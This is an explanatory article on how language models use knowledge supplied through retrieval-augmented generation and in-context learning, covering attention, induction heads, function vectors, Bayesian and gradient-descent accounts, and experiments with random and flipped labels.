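# Retrieval-augmented generation and in-context learning: how language models use knowledge supplied without retraining, and how reliably

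## How a model can use knowledge that is not in its weights

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. Once training ends, the knowledge inside the model stops growing, but two techniques can supply more without further training. In-context learning puts worked examples of a task into the model's input, as when someone pastes in three sample invoices and asks for a fourth in the same format. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and adds what it finds to the input alongside the question. A chat assistant that looks up today's exchange rate before replying is using RAG.

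Both techniques help only if the model uses the text in its input. That text doesn't change the model's weights, so understanding how it can affect the output requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### Tokens, weights and the context

A model works on tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. One widely used method splits "highest" into "high" and "est", an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

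The model computes its predictions using numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The text itself provides the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The weights stay fixed after training. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without being given a source.

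Knowledge that is not in a model's weights has to come in through the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: instructions, question, examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function without memory that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot seems to remember the previous remark only because the software around it sends that remark again.

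The context has a maximum length. For GPT-3 it was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Current limits are about five hundred times higher, enough for several long books. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and for the three smaller models beside it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which the input may take up 922,000. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a prompt of the maximum size costs about $18 at the doubled rate, not counting output. A mid-sized company's files would still not fit, so a person or a program has to choose what to include.

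### Attention

Text in the context affects the prediction through an operation called attention. It is the core of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three matrices of weights and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries of all tokens stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the output is

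softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

A query is usually interpreted as the kind of information that would help at one position in the text, a key as the kind of information a token can provide, and a value as the information itself. These are only interpretations, since training sets the three matrices and no engineer assigns them these meanings.

The formula first compares every query with every key by taking their dot product (QKᵀ), which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A high score means a good match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores from growing as the vectors get longer. In the original model d was 64, so each score was divided by 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would push the softmax into a range where training makes almost no progress. The softmax turns each row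 of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become shares of roughly 94%, 5% and 2%. Multiplying by V then adds up the values of all the tokens, weighted by their shares. The new vector at each position is therefore a blend of information from across the text, mostly from the tokens that matched best.

In a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the software sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero. The attention formula also does not account for word order, so the transformer needs a separate signal for each token's position. The original transformer ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

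The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the model computes Q, K and V from the text in its context. A document written after training ended can therefore influence the prediction as directly as any other text in that context.

Under the same formula, every token in view receives some share of the attention, and the shares must add up to 1, so each added page competes with the pages already there. The work also grows with the square of the length, because every token is compared with every other. Each of the parallel operations in each layer computes about 4 million scores for 2,048 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. This is why there are variants of attention that need less computation. Attention lets the model use a sentence on page 300, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

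### One formula for both methods

Write θ (theta) for the weights, x for the question, c for the supplied text, meaning the examples or documents placed in the context for the model to use, and y for an answer. The model gives the answer the probability

p_θ(y | x, c)

or in words, the probability of y given x and c, for a model with weights θ. Because the model writes one token at a time, this is a product of next-token probabilities:

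p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ(y₁ | x, c) × p_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, changes the model's weights, θ. In-context learning and RAG leave θ alone and change the context, c. For in-context learning, c holds demonstrations, each an input with its correct output. For RAG, it holds passages, which are pieces of documents that a search has returned. This difference matters a great deal to whoever builds the system but hardly at all to the computation, since in both cases the model predicts what follows the tokens it is given. Van Duijn and colleagues call the in-context case learning but not training, because the answers improve while the weights stay the same. The improvement lasts only as long as the text remains in c.

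Both methods got their present names and much of their form from papers of May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 and tested it without updating its weights. In the "few-shot" setting, the context held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new input for the model to complete. "One-shot" meant a single demonstration and "zero-shot" an instruction alone. Fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. The same approach had given poor results with an earlier, much smaller model, but GPT-3 sometimes matched systems fine-tuned for the task. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it had met in training.

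The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Earlier systems had combined language models with search, mostly to pick out short answers from the pages they found. Lewis and colleagues paired a retriever, which searches, with a generator, a language model that writes the answer. Their system searched Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words, and its generator had 400 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. They also fine-tuned the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes the question, so their method changed θ as well as c. Using an unmodified model came later and is now normal. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, define RAG as coupling a frozen language model with a searchable collection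 that its owner can update. The line between c and θ is still not perfectly sharp. For example, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate memory module on retrieved text, so that later questions can be answered without the search.

A model given supplied text still uses its parametric knowledge. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one retrieved passage strongly influenced the first word of the title "The Sun Also Rises", but its influence then faded, apparently because the generator could finish the title from its weights. An answer from p_θ(y | x, c) always depends partly on θ, and the text of the answer doesn't show how much.

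### Why not retrain the model?

The most obvious reason to give a model outside knowledge is that its training stops at a date. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for its current models. As of December 2026, even the Anthropic models lack about the last six months of events. Anthropic warns users that a model may give inaccurate information about anything after its cutoff. Tang and colleagues say that a model without the relevant knowledge tends to make up an answer, which is worse than giving no answer.

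A later training cutoff would not help a model answer questions about private material, such as a client's files or a firm's internal rules. This material was never in the training data, and its owner may have good reasons for keeping it out.

In principle the owner could fine-tune a model on those files. But that requires access to the weights, which the developers of closed models do not release, and Tang and colleagues note that such training costs more as the data grow and can damage abilities the model already had. Some developers used to offer fine-tuning as a service on their own machines, but OpenAI is phasing its service out. Since May 2026 it has refused training jobs from organisations that had never run one before. According to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, even active customers can start no new jobs after January 6,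 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning, but its model page lists web search and file search as supported tools.

People can also read documents and correct facts in them, such as the name of a president, which they can't do directly with a weight matrix. This advantage would remain even if retraining were cheap. To test the effect of editing the collection, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using Wikipedia from each date.

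| Wikipedia used for the search | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were identical throughout, so the whole difference in the answers comes from replacing the documents in c. The test was small and used only one kind of short question, and the system is hardly reliable, since it missed three in ten even when it had the right encyclopedia.

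### Sixteen weeks or twenty

A hypothetical company offered 16 weeks of parental leave and listed the figure on its public careers page for years, so a language model may well have learned it in training. After the model's cutoff, the company raised the leave to 20 weeks. Its internal document store holds both policies because nobody deleted the old one. An employee asks the company's assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?"

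With no documents in the context, the most probable answer is 16, or a figure typical of companies in general. RAG is supposed to put the new policy in the context c and so shift probability from the answer 16 to the answer 20. This process can fail at three points.

The search may not supply the right text. For example, it may return the old policy, or a page about holiday leave, instead of the new policy. The generator can then arrive at 20 only by luck, however capable it is, though a better search might fix the problem.

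The model can also fail to use text it was given. The new policy is in the context, perhaps on page 40 of a long bundle or next to the old policy, and the model still answers 16. In the notation above, c contains the correct answer, but p_θ(y | x, c) is higher for a different one. The search found the right text, so the error comes from how the model handles its input.

The model may also use supplied text that is false. Suppose whoever typed up the new policy wrote 26 instead of 20, or an outsider slipped a forged policy into the store. A model that repeats the figure is faithful to its source, meaning its answer follows from the supplied text, but the employee still gets a wrong number. Lewis and colleagues conceded in 2020 that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

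These failures can occur together. If the search returns only the old policy, the right text is missing and the model faithfully repeats a statement that is no longer true. The employee then reads "16 weeks", the same answer the model gives when the new policy is in its context but it doesn't use it.

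## How a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt

Given the lines "hot → cold", "big → small" and "clean →", a language model will probably write "dirty", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. The two completed pairs make "dirty" more probable, but the notation p_θ(y | x, c) doesn't show how the model computes that probability. In 2020, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training, and researchers have been trying to find out since.

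There are four main explanations of in-context learning. Two identify parts of the network that contribute to it: induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt, and function vectors, which represent the task. The other two describe the computation, either as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt shows or as a step of gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train models. An explanation based on parts and one based on computation can both be true of the same model.

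### Induction heads

A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each called a head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the pair makes B more probable when A appears again.

One example is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" occurs more than once. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that previous token. The vector for "D", the first token of "Dursley", then also records that "Mrs" came before it. When the text reaches another "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, produces a query that matches keys recording "Mrs" as the previous token. Most of its attention goes to "D", and its output raises the probability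 of "D". The circuit needs two layers because the keys must already contain information about the previous token when the induction head compares its query with them.

The same rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it doesn't depend on facts in the model's weights. It also helps the model copy from documents. If a policy contains "parental leave is 20 weeks" and the assistant has just written "parental leave is", an induction head can supply the 20. If the context also includes the old policy, which gave 16 weeks, the same search finds 16 too.

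Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to see how much in-context learning depends on these heads. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, this measure rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. (At 0.4 nats, the correct token in a typical text is about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.) Induction heads formed during the same period. In the Harry Potter passage, the models became much better at finishing a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

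To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear alongside it, Olsson and colleagues also altered the models. One-layer transformers normally form no induction heads and show little in-context learning. When the researchers let each key mix in the key of the previous token, which makes the circuit possible in a single layer, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that, in models with only attention layers, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads.

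The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no such switching-off experiments for their full-scale models and rated that evidence as correlational. Copying alone also does not explain the antonym example, since "dirty" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues conjectured that induction heads in large models can match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would let them continue a pattern without literal repetition.

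In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a more abstract kind of induction in Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it two random-token sequences of the form ABA or ABB, followed by an incomplete third, and it chose the right last token 95% of the time. Heads in early layers marked each token's role, A or B. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predicted which role came next, and later heads looked up the token with that role, which was still a token from the prompt. These were different heads from the ordinary induction heads, so the conjecture holds here only in the loose sense that the model performs induction over something other than literal tokens.

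### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of the task itself, which could be "give the opposite" or "name the capital". They extracted it in four steps:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the outputs in the demonstrations, as in "hot → small, big → cold", so that they no longer show a task. Then replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
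3. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448 heads.
4. Add up the average antonym outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

They then gave the model a new word with no demonstrations at all and added the function vector to its internal vector for the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation:

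| Model | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, function vector added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that Llama 2 could answer with ten demonstrations, so the 83.8% is the share of that ability that the vector restored, not the model's accuracy on all questions. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a phrase that called for a word's meaning, adding the antonym vector made it produce the opposite word 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%.

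The same vector worked for every query word, so it can't have contained the answer "dirty". It must have caused the model to look for opposites, using knowledge of words already in the weights. In line with this, adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, apparently because too few layers remained to find the opposite.

A function vector encodes the form of the answers in the demonstrations as well as the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with English–French translation and ended in "salty". An antonym vector from English demonstrations raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French demonstrations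 instead favoured the first tokens of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice demonstrations favoured an opening bracket.

The same model also had a more abstract representation of antonyms, but in other heads. Opiełka and colleagues selected heads whose outputs grouped by concept regardless of format. The vectors they built from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. When the formats matched, these vectors generally had a smaller effect than function vectors. The five highest-ranked heads for each kind of vector did not overlap in any of the four models tested. The heads that represent a concept most cleanly are therefore different from those that contribute most to the answer.

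### Which heads matter more

Researchers had proposed both induction heads and function-vector heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two directly in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model, they disabled a growing share of one type of head by replacing each head's output with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

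Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, and the difference grew with the size of the model. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but the two types are correlated. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled only the induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as when they lost random heads. In the smallest model, both types mattered about equally.

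Most of the apparent disagreement between this result and that of Olsson and colleagues comes from what each study measured. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their tests with the older measure, the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. A model can improve a lot on that measure by copying, because a long text repeats many names and phrases. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for both this copying and the different ability needed to name an antonym or a capital city.

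The two mechanisms may be linked. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads gradually developed from induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They conjectured that the copying done by induction heads is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

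Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that idea by training a model with a billion weights in a way that gave little reward for copying. Wherever an earlier pair of tokens in the text made the next token predictable, they left that prediction out of the training objective, which excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than an otherwise identical model trained normally, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads.

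Even so, the model could learn tasks from demonstrations. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals, it averaged 19.5% against the twin's 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that no demonstration contained the right answer, it outscored the twin, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads also developed, and the ability to learn from demonstrations appeared at about the same point in training as in the twin. The scores are low, the models are small, and the main comparison rests on one training run for each. Because some induction heads survived, the experiment doesn't rule out that a model needs a few of them. But the results make it hard to argue that few-shot learning depends on the sudden arrival of induction heads.

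On tasks whose answer does appear in the prompt, the model trained with little incentive to copy did worse than its twin in all but one of the cases where the difference was significant. A RAG system often has to repeat a name or a figure from a passage, so copying probably matters more for RAG than the antonym experiments suggest.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that induction heads take longer to form during training when the context is longer. It also cites earlier evidence that in-context learning depends on "bursty" training data, in which an item that has appeared once tends to appear again soon, as names do in a news story.

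### How several demonstrations combine

If a function vector represents the task, each demonstration has to contribute to it. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these contributions separately by blocking attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the query. This gave one vector per demonstration. A weighted sum of these vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the function vector of the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations also had most of the effect of adding the original function vector.

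With ordinary tasks, models tend to pay more attention to later demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which most demonstrations were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for instance, "put → put" could also mean "repeat the word", whereas "go → went" could not. In one such experiment, the three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten received 32% of the attention when the researchers prevented the demonstrations from drawing on one another, and 61% when they allowed it. Information from earlier demonstrations thus helps the model identify which ones are informative.

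Most of these measurements come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with checks on other models. The tasks were short mappings from one word to another, and it is unknown whether a long analytical task also has a vector that is a sum of its examples.

### Implicit Bayesian inference

A mechanism that adds up evidence from demonstrations and gives little weight to ambiguous ones looks a lot like statistical inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning works this way in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, before anyone had extracted a function vector. They started from the structure of training text. A biography often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model has to infer that it is reading a biography to predict the next word well. The same skill helps with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German",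 "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 most probably continued with "Polish".

Write t for a task the model might be facing. The probability of an answer is then an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(y | x, c) = Σ_t p(y | x, c, t) × p(t | x, c)

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a task is proportional to its prior probability (how common it was in training) times the probability of the prompt's contents given that task. If the demonstrations are roughly independent given the task, each one multiplies the odds between two tasks by the ratio of its probabilities under them.

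A prompt might list "Turkey → Istanbul", "Australia → Sydney" and "Canada → Toronto", and then end with "Switzerland →". Each city listed is the largest in its country but not the capital. Suppose lists of capitals are 19 times as common in the training text as lists of largest cities, but each of the three example lines is four times as probable in a list of largest cities as in a list of capitals, where it would be a mistake.

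| Demonstrations | Odds of "largest city" to "capital" | Probability of "largest city" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 : 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 : 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 : 19 | 77% |
| 4 | 256 : 19 | 93% |

The best guess is still Bern after two demonstrations and changes to Zurich after three. Three examples are enough because the model has already learned which city is the largest in Switzerland and only has to identify which kind of list this is. Identifying a known task takes far less information than learning a new one.

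Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each demonstration adds log 4, or about 1.39, against an initial deficit of log 19, or 2.94. Two demonstrations add 2.77, which is just too little, and three add 4.16, which is enough. An ambiguous demonstration is equally probable under both tasks, so it adds log 1, which is zero. This resembles what Wang and colleagues found in real models, where contributions add up and informative demonstrations get more weight. However, they measured vectors and attention and did not show that the sums correspond to probabilities of tasks.

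Xie and colleagues proved a version of this argument. A prompt made of separate examples differs from ordinary text, since a biography would not normally jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". They showed that the model's predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives enough information about the task to outweigh this difference. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that a simple random process, a hidden Markov model, generated each document. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists later work that relaxes such assumptions.

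The experiments used a small artificial dataset built to the same design. In-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that does not rely on attention. It depended on documents having a consistent underlying theme. The theory therefore explains why training on ordinary text might produce the ability, but it doesn't identify which parts of a transformer are responsible.

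*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) later compared small transformers with the best possible statistical rule. The two-layer models were trained to decide which of two random sources had produced a list of numbers, given labelled examples from both. The best rule compares how probable the list is under each source, as in the table above. When the sources differed in their spread, the models were right 83.0% of the time, against 84.0% for the best rule. When the sources differed in their averages, the models were right only 78.3% of the time, against 84.6%, and their outputs followed the rule much less closely on data outside the range used in training. At least in this setting, the models' inference is approximate and tuned to data like that used in training.

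A more basic restriction is that the proof requires the prompt's task to be among those in the training distribution. If a task has a prior probability of zero, its probability remains zero however many demonstrations follow. The Bayesian account, in its original form, therefore explains only how a model recognises tasks from that distribution.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

If a task is new to the model, it would have to learn part of the task from the demonstrations, as it would from training data. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention can carry out a step of ordinary training on the demonstrations while the model's weights stay fixed.

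The derivation uses linear regression. Each demonstration is a pair (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a list of numbers and y_i a single number, and the task is to find a list of coefficients w such that w·x_i is close to y_i. These coefficients belong to the small regression problem and are not the transformer's weights θ. The squared error is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent changes w in the direction that reduces this error fastest. The gradient is Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 it equals −Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η (eta) from zero gives

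w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for a new input x_q is

w·x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

Compare this with the attention formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V. Leave out the softmax and the scaling, use x_q as the query, the x_i as keys and the y_i as values, and the result is Σ (x_q·x_i) y_i. That is the same expression, with η absorbed into the weight matrices. A single layer of this "linear attention" therefore makes exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent would make. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over N demonstrations, which replaces η by η/N and changes nothing else.)

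With the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the sum of y_i x_i is 2 + 8 = 10. A step of size 0.1 gives w = 1 and predicts 3 for the input 3. A step of size 0.2 gives w = 2 and predicts 6, which is correct. The prediction depends on the step size, which the transformer's training sets to the value that works best across many regression tasks.

Attention can imitate gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a trained model does so. They trained a linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten demonstrations each. The layer's error matched that of one gradient step, and its weights matched the ones they had derived by hand. Models with several layers behaved like several gradient steps, and also learned a correction that made them better than plain gradient descent.

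Language models differ from this setting in important ways. They use softmax attention, have many more layers, and read text in which an input and its output are separate tokens, whereas the derivation packs x_i and y_i into one. Von Oswald and colleagues gave evidence that a trained transformer can combine the two in its early layers. They also expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

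Wang and colleagues point out a further problem with the mechanism. In the formula, a demonstration counts for more if its input resembles the query, because its weight is x_i·x_q. In the language models they examined, function-vector heads instead favoured demonstrations that made the task clear. In the example with cities, the formula would give "Turkey → Istanbul" more influence the more similar the vectors for Turkey and Switzerland were, although that similarity has no bearing on whether the list is about capitals. Chaudhry and Gadkari's small transformers didn't fit the formula well either. They did best on the task where this kind of similarity carries no information, and a simple similarity-weighted average of the labels matched their outputs poorly.

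The result is solid for linear regression and proves that a network with fixed weights can run a learning procedure on the contents of its context. There is little evidence so far that a language model does this when it completes "clean →".

### Several strategies in one model

Much of the early work looked for a single mechanism. Experiments with small transformers now suggest that the same network can learn several, and that which one it uses depends on its training.

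Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the transition probabilities stored in its weights, or it can count which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains not seen in training. Each strategy has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs.

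Models trained on few chains ended up memorising them, while models trained on many switched abruptly to counting. With an intermediate number, the models counted for a while, then switched to memorisation with more training and lost their ability to handle new chains. Counting relied on a statistical form of the induction head, while memorisation relied on a separate circuit that condensed the sequence into a representation of its chain. Later layers used this representation to adjust their response, much as they would use a function vector. One simple architecture therefore contained two mechanisms that had looked like rival theories of in-context learning.

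The Bayesian account can accommodate both. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same shifts between memorising and generalising in three other artificial settings, including linear regression. They described each strategy as Bayesian inference with a different prior. The memorising prior covers only the tasks in the training set, while the generalising prior covers the whole range those tasks came from. Memorising gives lower error on the training tasks but becomes more complex as their number grows. A formula with three fitted parameters, which weighed error against complexity, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

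Gradient descent is also compatible with this account, at least for regression. There the generalising strategy corresponds to ridge regression, a variant of least squares, and gradient steps on the squared error lead towards much the same solution. Gradient descent can therefore be a way of computing the result that Bayesian inference describes. Researchers disagree on the narrower questions of whether attention favours demonstrations that resemble the query or ones that reveal the task, and whether models need induction heads to learn tasks that involve no copying.

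Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from training. In these small models, the answer depends on how varied the training was and how long it lasted. Nobody can count the tasks in a large language model's training text, so the thresholds from these experiments don't carry over directly. Common tasks such as antonyms are certainly in that text, and recognition would be enough for them. But a company's private scheme for coding its invoices is not in the text, so a model that applies it correctly after three examples must at least be combining familiar operations in a way that appeared in no training document.

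## What examples in the prompt improve, and how far the gains can be trusted

Worked examples raised GPT-3's scores on most of the tests that Brown and colleagues ran in 2020, but the gains varied widely. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy with no examples, one example, and several (usually a few dozen).

| Test | None | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
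| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.7% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

GPT-3's accuracy on WebQuestions nearly tripled, rising 27 points, when the prompt included examples. These were other questions with their answers, so they would rarely have contained the fact that the new question asked for. Most of the gain presumably came from knowledge that was already in the weights but that the model failed to produce without examples. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. The same effect is clearer in translation from Romanian into English. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, GPT-3 scored 19.9 without examples, 38.6 with one and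 39.5 with 64. Nearly all of the gain came with the first example, and one pair of sentences is too little to teach a model Romanian.

On LAMBADA, unusually, one example was worse than none. The answer is always the last word of the passage, but an ordinary language model also gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples show that exactly one word is wanted. Brown and colleagues guessed that a model needs several of them to recognise the pattern, although the test without examples also used a different layout, which makes the comparison less clear. Their guess fits the Bayesian account. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that examples have to pass before they help.

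The gains from examples generally grew with the size of the model, but they can still be small in a recent model. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), five examples changed the scores of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, by between −0.7 and +5.0 points on six tests of language understanding.

### Random labels

If examples mainly show which task to do, a few mistakes in them should matter little. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) went further and drew every example's label at random while keeping the inputs, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Most prompts held 16 examples.

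Giving the examples random labels lowered nearly all the models' scores by between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the models Min and colleagues checked did better than with no examples, though GPT-J dropped nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Prompts that listed only the inputs or only the labels worked about as well as giving no examples, or worse. So the models took the kind of text, the permitted answers and the layout from the examples, but they already associated glowing reviews with the word "positive". *Shortcuts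 or Memorisation?* reports a similar result for OLMo 3 7B, where deleting every noun from the five examples changed the scores by at most 2.6 points.

Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. Wies, Levine and Shashua reached much the same view from theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They proved that a model trained on text from a mixture of tasks can efficiently pick out one of those tasks from examples, and they described this as identifying a task more than learning it.

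The average loss is small, but some losses are large. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of questions with a fixed set of answers, and left open whether the result holds when a model writes free text.

### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead of randomising them. They gave each model 16 examples per class, with positive reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. GPT-3 itself fell only to about the level of guessing, and small models from other families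 hardly changed their answers.

In another test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so that models could learn what each label meant only from the examples. Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones very little. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the version with 540 billion scored well above chance.

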